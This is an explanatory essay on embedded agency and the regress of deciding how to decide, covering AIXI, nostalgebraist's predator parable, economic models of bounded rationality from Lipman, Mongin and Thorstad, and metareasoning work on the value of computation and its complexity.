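# Embedded agency and self-justification: can a resource-bound agent defend its own policy from inside its environment?

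## The question: an agent inside its world that must answer for how it decides

An embedded agent is a decision-maker that is a physical part of the world it reasons about. People, animals, firms and running computer programs are all embedded agents. Each has limited time, memory and energy, and must use some of them to think before it can act. Most formal theories of rational choice instead describe an outside agent, which receives observations from its environment and sends back actions without using any resources to think. Economists, computer scientists, logicians and philosophers have all studied what changes when the agent is part of the environment and its thinking uses resources. One especially awkward consequence is that such an agent must decide how to decide, and has no obvious way of showing that it does so well.

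In this literature, a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations. An agent's overall policy is everything that determines what it does, including how it chooses and improves its own strategies. In a 2019 forum post, the writer nostalgebraist asked whether an agent could represent its overall policy to itself accurately enough to defend it.

### The agent outside

That theory is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It remains a reference point: Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, still describe the theory around it as the well-understood endpoint of machine intelligence. AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle k the agent sends an action a<sub>k</sub>, and the environment returns an observation o<sub>k</sub> and a numerical reward r<sub>k</sub>.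 This goes on until cycle m, the end of the agent's life. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent as a single formula, which is easier to read in two steps. Let e<sub>t</sub> stand for the observation and reward of cycle t taken together, and let the subscript 1:m mark a whole sequence from the first cycle to the last:

$$w(a_{1:m}, e_{1:m}) = \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\,a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

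$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big(\sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t\Big)\, w(a_{1:m}, e_{1:m})$$

The first step gives every possible history a weight, w. Each q is a computer program that represents one way the world might work, and U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The sum includes every program that, given the agent's actions, would have produced exactly the observations and rewards so far and would go on to produce a particular imagined future. A program of length ℓ(q) bits has weight 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler worlds count for more. In the second step, the bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end. The alternating sums and maxima then work back from the last cycle to the present, averaging over what the environment might send and choosing the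 agent's best action at each cycle.

Suppose AIXI has one cycle left and only two programs still fit its past, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program gets four times the weight of the longer one, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. Under the shorter program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. Under the longer one, the right button gives 10 and the left gives nothing. The expected reward is 0.8 for left and 2 for right, so AIXI presses right, even though it assigns an 80% probability to getting nothing. With more cycles left, it would also count the value of learning which program is true.

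Hutter argues that no other agent can do at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. This claim rests on strong assumptions. Someone must fix the possible actions and perceptions, the machine U and the lifetime m in advance. The environment must follow some computable law, and it can interact with the agent only through actions and perceptions. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines that share one tape for actions and one for perceptions. Each also has a private work tape that the other cannot reach, so nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is running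 his brain.

AIXI also has the unlimited computing power it needs. At best, a procedure can keep revising its answer to the formula until the answer settles, but there is no general way to tell when it has settled. Hutter's cut-down version, AIXItl, competes only with agents whose programs have at most l bits and run for at most t steps, yet its running time is still of the order t·2<sup>l</sup>. For l = 100, 2<sup>l</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>.

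As Wyeth and Hutter point out, AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. None of its candidate environments can therefore contain AIXI itself, though some contain approximations of it. In 2012 Hutter had asked whether AIXI has a model of its own algorithm, but he left the question open. AIXI's formula also leaves out the time and other resources that thinking takes, and assumes that all computation finishes between one perception and the next action. AIXI never has to choose between acting now and thinking for longer, so it never needs a policy for making that choice.

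### The agent inside

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, and she differs from Alexei in four ways.

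Emmy has no fixed inputs and outputs. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to scores and choose the presses with the highest score. Emmy's choice is itself a fact about the world that contains her, and she will take only one of her options. To find the value of an action A, a standard agent works out the probability of each outcome B given A, which is P(A and B) divided by P(A). If Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain that she will not do A, both quantities are zero and the division is undefined.

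She is also smaller than her world. A complete model of it would have to include a complete model of her, which would be as big as she is. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes this argument by modeling the agent as an automaton that the environment simulates within a finite part of its own state, so the environment necessarily has more capacity than any agent in it. This size limit undercuts the usual account of learning, in which an agent starts with a list of possible worlds that includes the true one and crosses off those that the evidence contradicts.

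MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* allows that even a small agent might know the exact laws of physics and the starting conditions, since these could have a short description, yet be able to work out very few of their consequences. Similarly, an agent might have its own program code and still be unable to predict what the code will do next week.

The remaining two features are that Emmy can reason about her own thinking and change it, and that she is made of parts. She can change her thinking for better or worse, and she has to judge a proposed change with the faculties she has before making it. Her parts are made of the same stuff as everything else. Other things in the world can damage them, and they can work against each other. For example, a subroutine she sets up to make money for some larger aim may pursue money at the expense of that aim. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the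 four features as separate problems: Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts, and a world much bigger than she is may contain copies of her, in which case her outputs can't be cleanly separated from the rest of the world.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025) call them "decoupled", and build embedded agents that predict their own actions along with everything else.

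Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI explains rational action only by making the agent far larger than its world. They argue that an embedded agent has problems which no approximation to AIXI would solve, because AIXI does not have those problems. Their objection is not that AIXI is too slow to run, since they support studying an idealised model to understand a phenomenon, with no intention of running it.

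### The thinker and the predator

Nostalgebraist wrote a three-part parable about how to divide limited resources between acting, thinking, and improving the way one thinks.

An agent spends much of its effort on one computation that it needs for its decisions. The best method it knows takes a number of steps that grows as N<sup>n</sup>, where N is the size of the problem. The agent suspects that a better method exists, but looking for one would take resources away from using the old one. It looks anyway, and almost at once finds a method whose steps grow as N<sup>n−1</sup>. If N is 1,000, the computation now takes roughly a thousandth as many steps for every later decision. The search was clearly worthwhile. Could the agent have known this beforehand and acted on it?

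The agent now sees that it needs a procedure for deciding when to invest in better methods, so it drafts one. The procedure itself uses resources, but it directs the research well and all the agent's algorithms get faster. Since the procedure is only a first draft, the agent diverts some effort to improving it too. This again succeeds almost immediately, and Nostalgebraist repeats his question.

Many levels later, the agent is working on a way to improve the procedure that improves the procedure below it. At the object level, where it decides what to do in the world, it has not moved for a very long time, and a stupid, fast predator eats it.

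The agent followed the same habit throughout. In hindsight, the habit was right in the first two episodes and wrong in the last, but the agent could not tell the cases apart when it had to decide. One reader of the post objected that the first episode is no mystery, because a better algorithm has a break-even point. If the search takes C steps and the new method saves s steps per decision, the search breaks even after C/s decisions, so a million-step search that saves a thousand steps each time breaks even at the thousandth decision. The arithmetic is right, but the agent learns C and s only by searching, and it does not know whether it will live to make a thousand decisions. Estimating those quantities is a further computation, which also takes steps and might also be improved, so the regress begins again.

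### Interior and boundary

The regress has to stop somewhere. In nostalgebraist's terms, an agent's interior consists of the beliefs and procedures it has tested against alternatives. Its boundary is the outermost part, which it has not tested because its resources ran out. His example is a business that reviews each project when the project ends. The business also reviews its review process and improves it over time, but it does not review those second-order reviews, so they are its boundary. If it started reviewing them, they would become part of the interior, and the method it used to review them would become the new boundary.

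This is uncomfortable because every justification depends on the boundary, which is the part with the least scrutiny. Suppose the agent spent a second looking for a faster algorithm. It did so because its procedure for allocating research recommended it, and it follows that procedure because the procedure did better than its rivals. But another procedure chose the rivals and the test. Eventually the agent can say only, as nostalgebraist puts it, "I'm doing the best I can, okay!", because it has reached something it has never compared with anything.

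In a simple enough world, an agent could justify how it decides. If it faced a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, and was certain that this was its whole situation, it might calculate the best balance between trying new machines and playing the best so far, then follow it. Real agents lack that certainty, and nostalgebraist adds that even a perfect model of the world and its inhabitants would be too large for an agent to hold and too slow to help. An agent instead has detailed models of fragments of the world, models of how it makes those models, and so on. Each level covers more than the one below but shares the same finite resources, so the models get coarser.

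He calls the outermost one a cartoon. It shows a stick figure in a lab coat with one hand on a lever marked "action", peering at a screen marked "observations", while an arrow marked "optimization" curls back into the picture. The figure is the outside agent. When an embedded agent tries to picture its entire policy at once, the image available to it is of this other kind of agent, which has clean inputs and outputs and uses no resources to think. An argument that the stick figure behaves rationally therefore does not defend the embedded agent that drew it.

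Another commenter doubted that the levels were real. They argued that a procedure that decides when to revise itself is already reasoning about itself, so it needs no second procedure above it, and anything it learns about deciding well will help it at every level. Nostalgebraist replied that no single function could make all of an agent's decisions, because one capable enough to work in general would have a lot of internal structure, and the small steps inside it would be decisions that the whole function had not made. The commenter's proposal does avoid an endless series of procedures, each above the last, but it leaves the self-revising procedure in the boundary unless something has tested it.

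### Floors and ceilings

Demski, replying to the post, suggested that "boundary" covered two things. An agent's floor is its foundation, either the axioms it reasons from or a basic framework such as Bayesian probability. Its ceiling is the point at which it stops considering what to think about and acts on fast heuristics. An agent that questions its floor runs into logical barriers of the kind associated with Gödel's theorem. MIRI studies these barriers in its work on "tiling" agents, which try to trust successors that reason as they do. Computational complexity limits the ceiling, since no agent can have perfect heuristics for fast thinking.

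His example was AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. It has neural networks that quickly propose moves and evaluate positions, and a slower search that looks ahead through possible games. The networks are ceiling because the program can adjust them easily and often, and each adjustment helps the search. The model of the game is floor because it makes the search possible. Demski thought floors more dangerous to alter, because a change to the floor tends to shift the whole ceiling, while a change to the ceiling doesn't affect the floor. He also named a theoretical ceiling that needs nothing above it, logical induction, which is a method of learning which of one's own heuristics to trust. He conceded that logical induction is so slow that it is the agent that gets eaten in the parable.

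The distinction changed in the comments. One reader thought AlphaGo's ceiling must be the fixed rule that updates its networks, since that rule is its highest level and AlphaGo cannot question it; the networks' evaluations were just object-level policy. The same reader suspected that the levels are mixed together in humans, with everyday heuristics influencing how people revise their heuristics. Demski then offered a more general version, in which the floor is whatever happens in a very short time, such as one use of the network weights, and the ceiling is the entire process of learning and acting. This version puts AlphaGo's networks on the floor, whereas his original put them in the ceiling, and he admitted that it made the idea somewhat trivial because it could apply to anything. The original version is more useful. Even if a given agent cannot be divided cleanly into floor and ceiling,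 logical obstacles still differ from shortages of time, and more computing power relieves only the shortages.

Nostalgebraist said he was mainly interested in ceilings as they exist in real agents. He wrote that being able to assess quick heuristics is one thing, but being able to assess them quickly is better. Suppose an agent uses a hundred heuristics a second and needs one second to justify each use. Every second of activity then adds a hundred seconds of justification to the queue, and the agent never catches up. A stronger agent might be able to justify what this one does, but this one could not. He concluded that a theory of good ceilings has to be fast enough for the agent to use, and that a version that works but is impractically slow would be a contradiction in terms. Demski and Garrabrant do not require their answers to run at all, which suits someone who wants to understand embedded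 agents, but an agent that has to answer for itself needs nostalgebraist's standard.

### What an answer would have to supply

The post's practical motive was to assess advanced AI systems. Nostalgebraist reasoned that if people can judge a proposed system by some method, a system at least as capable as they are could apply that method to itself. It would follow that if the system cannot judge itself this way, people cannot judge it this way either. The inference is doubtful as it stands, because self-assessment may fail for reasons unrelated to capability. Demski and Garrabrant observe that someone who studies a decision problem from outside has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, and that the agent inside cannot solve it in the same way.

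Two questions remain whether or not that argument succeeds. The first is whether an embedded agent can hold more than a crude description of its overall policy, including its policy for choosing strategies. The second is whether it can justify that policy without relying on something it never examined. An agent might do one without the other. It could store its complete code but have no argument for it, or have a sound general argument for a policy whose next action it could not predict.

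The comments on the post include early sketches of three forms a defence could take, one of which is a proof. A reader described an agent that takes an action only when it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic and the number of steps left before the universe ends, that the action is good. If a faster way of checking proofs exists, the agent can in principle prove that switching to it is an improvement, and then switch. The agent does not examine the axioms or its habit of relying on them.

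A defence could also guarantee how well the agent does relative to rival strategies. Another reader described a learning system with an unchangeable core that discovers how best to use a computer attached to it. The core is the boundary, and a theorem justifies it by limiting its regret, which is how much worse it does than the best strategy in a stated comparison class. Such a theorem does not require the agent to have a perfect model of the world, but it does not cover strategies outside the class.

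An agent could also defend its policy by pointing to its good record. Engineers who tune learning systems sometimes tune the tuning method as well, but rarely go further. A commenter gave two reasons for stopping there. Each added level seems to bring less improvement, and the number of trials multiplies, so comparing ten options at each of three levels takes a thousand trials. He granted that nobody can prove the first reason. It rests on past results, as does any defence based on a good record, and those results may not continue. In the parable, every investment had succeeded until the predator arrived.

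## The regress of deciding how to decide

Finding the best action takes effort, so an agent should decide how much effort to spend on finding it. That decision also takes effort, so the agent should decide how much to spend on making it, and the same reasoning applies at every level above. Economists and philosophers discussed this regress for decades before nostalgebraist wrote his parable. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) begins with a puzzle that Savage posed in 1967. Someone who bets on a distant digit of π already knows enough, in principle, to work the digit out. Standard expected utility theory therefore requires him to bet as if he had done so, even if the calculation would take more effort than the prize is worth. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox.

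Complexity theory supports the first step of the regress, that finding the best action can take a great deal of computation. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) studies an agent that receives a signal and knows what process produced it, like an investor who reads a company's accounts and understands how the company prepared them. Under a standard but unproven assumption about computation, no method can find the best action for every such process and signal in a practical time (one that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size), unless one action is best whatever the truth is. This holds even with only two possible signals, but it is a worst-case result, so many particular problems may still be easy. Liu also shows that when the number of possible signals is limited, an agent can come close to the best average result by random sampling. More confidence takes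 more samples, so the agent still has to decide how many to take.

### An extra level that may or may not pay

Suppose an agent has 1,000 units of computation, each of which does one unit of useful work. If the agent spends 100 units designing an algorithm that is twice as fast, the remaining 900 do 1,800 units of work, which is 800 more than the agent would have done without the design step.

The agent could also start one level higher and spend 50 units on better design methods, which would reduce the units needed for design from 100 to 60. That would leave 890 units, which would do 1,780 units of work at double speed, so the agent would get less done than without the extra level. But better methods might also lead to a better algorithm. If the speed-up were 2.5 times, the 890 units would do 2,225 units of work. Any speed-up above about 2.02 would justify the extra level, but the agent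 finds out the true figure only after it has spent the 50 units.

The agent could first estimate the odds. Suppose the speed-up will be either 2 or 2.5, and the agent gives 2.5 a 5% chance. The extra level then yields 1,802 on average, barely more than the 1,800 from design alone. If the agent can use 5 units on a check that reveals the speed-up in advance, the average rises to 1,811, because the agent works on better methods only when they will help. If the check takes 11 units, the average falls to 1,799, less than either option yields without the check. To decide whether to run the check, the agent must know how many units it takes and how far to trust the 5% figure. Finding out either takes more computation.

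*Cognitive Economics* credits Conlisk's *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996) with emphasizing this problem, and adds that working out how long to spend on a decision is almost always strictly harder than the decision itself. The example fits this description because the agent compares 1,000 with 1,800 to decide whether to design at all, but to decide about the check it also needs two possible speed-ups, a probability and the resources the check would use. *Cognitive Economics* suggests that many more papers in applied economic theory would include the cost of making decisions if it were not for the regress.

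### Does the regress settle?

An endless regress is not always a problem. In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the theory that an act is intelligent only if intelligent planning came before it. He argued that the theory was absurd because the planning would need earlier planning, and so on forever. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that many endless series are harmless. In game theory, for example, players have common knowledge of the rules if everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end, and theorists use this idea without difficulty. Mongin considers a regress of decisions harmless if, from some level on, each further level leads to the same decision.

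He argues that optimization can fail this test, using a model adapted from more abstract work that he and Bernard Walliser published in 1988. A firm chooses its output d when the wage is e, and its profit is U(e, d). An ordinary optimizer follows the rule r<sub>1</sub>*, which gives the most profitable output at each wage. But the firm pays programmers to work out its rule, at a cost C<sub>1</sub>. Once it counts that cost, it needs a second rule, r<sub>2</sub>*, which selects a first-level rule r for each wage:

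$$r_1^*(e) = \arg\max_{d}\, U(e, d)$$

$$r_2^*(e) = \arg\max_{r}\, \big[\,U(e, r(e)) - C_1(e, r)\,\big]$$

Working out r<sub>2</sub>* has a cost of its own, which appears only in the calculation at level 3. No level includes its own cost.

Mongin then assumes that a rule with more distinct decisions costs more. Suppose the best output is 8 when wages are low and 5 when they are high. The level 1 rule contains both decisions. At level 2, the firm can get the same output more cheaply by adopting the rule "always 8" when wages are low and "always 5" when they are high, since each contains only one decision. But the rule for choosing between them contains two decisions, so a calculation at level 3 replaces it in the same way. The series never settles unless the best output is the same at every wage.

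This result has a limited scope. If a rule's cost depends only on how many decisions it contains, the firm makes 8 or 5 units whichever level it has reached, and only the rule behind that output keeps changing. Mongin notes that the wage affects costs at every level of his model and that the regress would behave very differently if it did not. He also says that he has an argument against optimization, not an impossibility theorem. Still, an unsettled rule is a problem for an agent that has to defend its policy, because the agent would give that rule as its reason.

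Defenders of optimization might object that real agents consider only a few levels of deciding how to decide. Mongin answers that agents who optimize only up to some level may not really be optimizing. An economist could say that these agents also optimize at the higher levels without knowing it, but would then have to define the costs at those levels, which brings the regress back.

A critic might also object that every method of deciding leads to a regress. Mongin agrees, but says that some of these regresses settle. He calls a use of a principle reflectively coherent if applying the principle to that use leads to the same conclusion. A firm could optimize up to level n and, at every higher level, accept the rule from the level below. This routine settles by construction, though he admits that it may be grossly inefficient. It also gives the firm no reason to prefer one value of n to another,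 since it would settle at any of them.

### A complete list of options

Lipman set out to show that economists can, without contradiction, model an agent with limited rationality as choosing optimally. In his example, one action pays $100. The other pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent knows this rule but not whether the number is prime, so it has to treat the payoff as random. It could also test the number, so a complete model has to include that option. The agent may not know how hard the test is or whether its calculator can do it, so the model must also include this uncertainty and the ways to reduce it, such as buying a book of algorithms.

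Write D<sub>n</sub> for the agent's options at level n and S<sub>n</sub> for what it is uncertain about at that level. Each set leads to the next:

$$D_0 \to S_0 \to D_1 \to S_1 \to D_2 \to \cdots$$

Lipman looks for a fixed point, a pair of sets D and S where S covers all the agent's uncertainty about the options in D, and D contains every way the agent can reduce the uncertainty in S. At such a point, another level of deciding how to decide would add nothing.

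In general, the finite levels do not lead to a fixed point, even taken together. A procedure could do one calculation from level 1, then one that first appears at level 2, then one that first appears at level 3, and so on without end. This procedure belongs to no finite level, but it becomes an option once all the finite levels are in place, and the agent may be uncertain about it. Lipman therefore continues the series with transfinite numbers, which extend counting past all the finite ones, and proves that a long enough series always reaches a fixed point. He has to limit how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single calculation can draw on, because without some such limit there would always be more possible calculations than the model could cover.

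An embedded agent is an easier case. If each calculation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many aspects of the uncertainty, and the number of steps is limited, then the finite levels together are enough, although there are infinitely many of them.

At the fixed point, Lipman assumes that the agent chooses whatever it perceives as best. He sees no alternative, since it is hard to explain why anyone would perceive one option as best and choose another. This solves the modeling problem but does little to help the agent defend its policy. The economist, not the agent, works through the series, and the proof does not show how to construct the fixed point. The model takes the agent's perceptions as given, and Lipman accepts that they may be badly wrong. In nostalgebraist's terms, these perceptions are the agent's boundary. Lipman also observes that no procedure can resolve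 the uncertainty about itself.

He described Mongin and Walliser's conclusions as quite different from his own, but his theorem is compatible with the model of the firm. A complete list of options can exist even if an agent that optimizes one level at a time never settles on a rule, and the list does not help an agent that cannot survey it.

### Rational deliberation and irrational action

Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, studies the regress together with a problem he calls rational irrationality. For example, someone booking a hotel room for a conference might save effort by taking the first room she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. She passes over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and books a barely satisfactory one near the top of her price range. Her method was sensible and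 she applied it correctly, yet she would probably change her mind if she saw the two rooms side by side. Frank Knight concluded in 1921 that when deliberating is more trouble than it is worth, it is rational to be irrational.

Thorstad wants a solution to the regress to avoid that paradox, identify the decision problem a limited agent faces, show that the problem normally has a rational answer, and explain how such an agent could plausibly face it. He doubts that transfinite series like Lipman's have much to do with the problems limited agents face.

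Most researchers on bounded rationality follow the economist Herbert Simon in calling behavior rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. On this view, the hotel booking was rational. Thorstad objects with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, though it costs 5. He argues that they may still be managing their thinking well, since checking every quick answer would take too much effort and any sensible policy of occasional checks lets some errors through. But their answer is still wrong, and the shortcut was a poor one here. If managing one's thinking well made all the resulting thinking and answers rational, nothing in this case would be irrational.

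Another approach is to lower the standard, so that an action only has to be good enough. Jon Elster used this idea to end the regress by having the agent stop deliberating at some level and take a satisfactory option. Thorstad replies that nothing guarantees a satisfactory result when an agent acts without further thought. Settling for good enough also involves decisions. The hotel guest had to choose her $150 limit and the order to view rooms in, and she might have had to decide when to relax her demands. She could deliberate about any of these, so the regress continues.

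Thorstad prefers to judge actions and ways of deliberating separately. Each is rational if no alternative has a higher expected value, and for ways of deliberating this includes the time and effort they take. The hotel guest deliberated rationally and then made an irrational booking, which is no more paradoxical than a good method giving a bad result. Thorstad applies the same distinction to a mother with so many urgent demands on her attention that she borrows too much and loses her home. The loan was irrational, but the way she divided her attention may not have been, and he thinks the second point usually deserves at least as much emphasis as the first.

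On this account, the agent faces a separate problem at each level where it has real options, probably only the first few. Each problem can have a rational answer by itself, so the agent doesn't need to solve them all at once, and the answer to a high-level problem may be to do nothing. The agent also doesn't need a detailed picture of these problems. Thorstad cites work suggesting that people control their own thinking largely by attending to feelings that arise as they deliberate.

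This seems the most convincing of the three accounts of what is rational. Lin (2014) describes the regress problem as that of explaining why it is rational to stop deliberating, as people do in daily life. Thorstad can answer that stopping is rational when continuing would have lower expected value. In the worked example, an agent that would otherwise stay with design alone should skip the check if the check takes 11 units. One agent might skip it after an accurate estimate and another out of habit, and both would be right. But nostalgebraist asked whether the agent could defend what it did. The second agent could not, and the first could cite only its estimate, which came from a procedure it may never have examined.

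### Where an agent might stop

An agent can stop too early if it follows the natural rule of adding levels until the returns diminish. In the worked example, the first level of design added 800 units of work, and the next would either lose 20 or add 425. Suppose it loses 20 and the agent stops. One more level might have used 30 units and raised the speed-up to 4, letting the agent do 3,440 units of work with the remaining 860 units. Because it stopped, the agent never finds this out. The rule also would not have saved the agent in the parable, because its investments had all been worthwhile.

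Each added level of deciding how to decide multiplies the number of trials, so an agent's resources limit the number of levels more firmly than the returns from adding them do. An agent that knows its resources knows where it must stop, but not whether it should stop sooner. Researchers in artificial intelligence have a formula for the value of a further computation, but the agent has to estimate its inputs.

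When a commenter proposed one self-revising procedure in place of a tower of procedures, nostalgebraist objected that parts of it would act without the whole. A simple argument supports him. Suppose the procedure must compare two numbers to decide whether to spend 50 units on better design methods. If it had to run in full before every comparison to decide whether the comparison was worth making, that run would include another comparison, which would need its own full run first, and the procedure would never compare anything. So it must take some steps without reviewing them first. It can review them afterward, but only by taking further steps it has not yet reviewed.

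The commenter replied that part of the procedure can already reason about improvements, so its way of judging when to attempt one is built in. That is probably true of any agent that works, but it means the agent relied on the method before it could test it. The procedure might later examine and approve the method, which raises the separate problem of circular justification.

The same commenter also suggested that the last level need not be arbitrary, because it was selected by the pressures that created the agent, such as the predator in the parable. If predators eat the agents that deliberate too long, most of the survivors will have some limit on deliberation, even if none of them knows why. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes similar systems, in which a slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, constrains a faster inner learner. The inner learner can plan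 ahead but may be pursuing the wrong thing. The outer process is crude, but it responds to what really happened. It can also end the regress, because it doesn't deliberate and so never has to decide how much to deliberate.

However, selection may be a poor test of an agent's last level. According to the essay, a business makes millions or billions of decisions, but bankruptcy provides only one yes-or-no result for all of them. Suppose a better rule for ending deliberation raises a firm's chance of survival from 50% to 51%. Among 500 firms with the rule and 500 without it, we would expect 255 and 250 survivors, but chance alone typically produces a gap of about 16. With about 20,000 firms of each kind, the expected gap due to the rule would be twice the typical gap due to chance.

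Selection also loses its gains unless successful rules are copied faithfully. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that firms do not evolve much because they cannot copy themselves as bacteria can. Selection among cultures is also weak, because cultures rarely die out and their practices change quickly. Selection has had a much larger effect on organisms, which reproduce reliably and in large numbers. Economists who replace optimization with an evolutionary model still make unexamined assumptions, since, as Lipman notes, they must assume something about behavior to generate the evolutionary process.

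An agent could still cite its own or its ancestors' survival as evidence that its last level works. That evidence covers only the rivals that existed and the conditions in which they competed, and the agent has to use its own methods to judge whether those conditions still hold. In the worked example, an agent that inherited a rule of stopping after one level of design would win as long as the extra level yielded 1,780 units of work. If the extra level began to yield 2,225, the agent would forgo 425 units every time it used the rule.

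## Choosing the best program for the machine: metareasoning and bounded optimality

An agent that asks whether a check is worth its 11 units of computation is putting a price on its own thinking. Computer scientists call this metareasoning. In the formula they use, the value of a computation is the expected value of the best act after computing, minus the value of the best act now, minus the cost of computing:

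$$\mathrm{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid \text{result of } c]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)] - \mathrm{cost}(c)$$

Here c is the computation and U(a) is the actual value of act a. Suppose act A is worth 10 and act B is worth either 5 or 14, with equal chance. B averages 9.5, so an agent that had to act now would choose A. If it first finds out what B is worth, it gets 14 from B half the time and 10 from A the other half, for an average of 12. If finding out lowers utility by 1, the net value is 12 − 10 − 1 = 1, so the agent should find out before acting. If finding out lowered utility by more than 2, the agent should choose A immediately. If B were worth either 5 or 9, finding out would have no benefit, because the agent would choose A in both cases.

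*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to two separate 1968 papers, one by James Matheson and one by the statistician I. J. Good, who wanted to control the search in a chess program. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later built it into a general theory. In that theory, the agent's situation at the meta level is its current beliefs. Its possible moves are the computations it could do next, plus one move that ends the thinking and takes whichever act looks best.

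This resembles the row of slot machines that nostalgebraist used as a simple world, but Hay and colleagues point out two differences. A gambler who tries a bad machine loses money, while an agent that simulates a bad act uses only computation, so it can reasonably examine acts that look poor. Methods for slot machines are also designed for trials that go on forever, so they contain no rule for when to stop thinking and act.

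### Computations that pay only in combination

The formula calculates the value of one computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterward. Suppose A is still worth 10, but B is worth 15 if two independent facts both hold and 4 otherwise. Each fact has an even chance of holding, and checking either one reduces the agent's utility by 0.5. If the agent confirms one fact, B's average rises to 9.5, which is still below 10. Neither check can change the agent's choice by itself, so the formula gives each a value of −0.5 and the agent checks neither fact.

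The agent should start checking. If it checks one fact, and checks the other only when the first holds, it takes B for 15 a quarter of the time and A for 10 otherwise, an average of 11.25. It makes 1.5 checks on average, at a cost of 0.75, so the plan gains 0.5 over taking A without checking. *Learning to select computations* (2017) covers this case by defining the value of a computation as the expected improvement from doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. Under this definition, the agent has to work out the best way to continue before it can value the first step.

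Hay and colleagues call the one-step rule myopic and prove that it may stop too early but never too late, because the optimal rule continues computing whenever the myopic rule does. They also test a "blinkered" rule, which allows for any number of further computations, provided they all concern the same act. In simulated choices among 25 acts, the blinkered rule lost less than its competitors over a wide range of penalties per computation. The myopic rule stopped improving early, once no single computation could change its choice. The blinkered rule would also solve the problem of the two facts, since both concern B.

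The best order of computations can even depend on acts that the computations don't concern. In an example from the same paper, a risky act is worth −1.5 or 1.5, a safer act is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third act has a known value. Learning the value of either uncertain act subtracts 0.2 from the agent's utility. If the third act is worth −2, the best plan that examines the risky act first yields 1.05 on average, and the best plan that examines the safer act first yields 1.01. If the third act is worth 1, these averages are 1.14 and 1.20, so the agent should examine the safer act first. The agent therefore can't find the best order by giving each computation a fixed priority regardless of the other acts available.

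An optimal agent can also think for a long time. Hay and colleagues prove that its average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If perfect information is worth 2 and the cost of each computation is 0.01, the average is at most 200. But the agent can think for longer than that about a particular decision, and the total cost can even exceed what the decision was worth. Suppose one act succeeds half the time and another succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. The agent simulates the second act to find out which, and each simulated failure cancels a simulated success. Whenever the counts are equal, the agent is back where it started and has the same reason to continue as before, so it may follow the best rule and still think for what proves, in hindsight, to be far too long.

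Rough versions of the formula have worked well in games. Russell and Wefald (1989) showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that the one-step assumption was "untenable in general". Their Othello program still used it, and soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions in the same way and examined many more of them. Hay and colleagues added an estimate of the value of computation to a Go program, but used it only to choose which first moves to simulate and when to stop. On a small board, the modified program won up to 64% of its games against the original.

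### The difficulty of choosing what to think about

These programs succeed because their rules for choosing computations are quick to apply, but the best rule may not be. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, studied three tasks that most metareasoning systems would have to handle and found that all three are at least NP-hard. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a practical time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

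One task is to divide thinking time among several problems. For example, a newspaper has until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much money any amount of computing will save in each. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it can save 4 units by spending all six on the third city, so one extra hour changes the whole plan. The problem becomes easy if each extra hour spent on a city saves less than the one before, but real algorithms often have a set-up phase in which nothing improves.

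Deciding which acts to evaluate is also NP-hard, even if each act takes at most one step to evaluate and can only turn out to be worth −1, 0 or 1. The hardest of the three tasks is choosing a series of tests to identify one's situation. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot at the edge of a gap, which may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. The robot can check whether it is inside a building, drop something and listen for it to land, or see whether it can walk around the gap. It must be certain what the gap is before it moves, because a mistake would destroy it. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, since a yes on that test is the only single result that can identify the gap. If it has time for two, it should drop something first. In general this task is PSPACE-hard, and researchers believe that such problems are harder than the hardest ones in NP.

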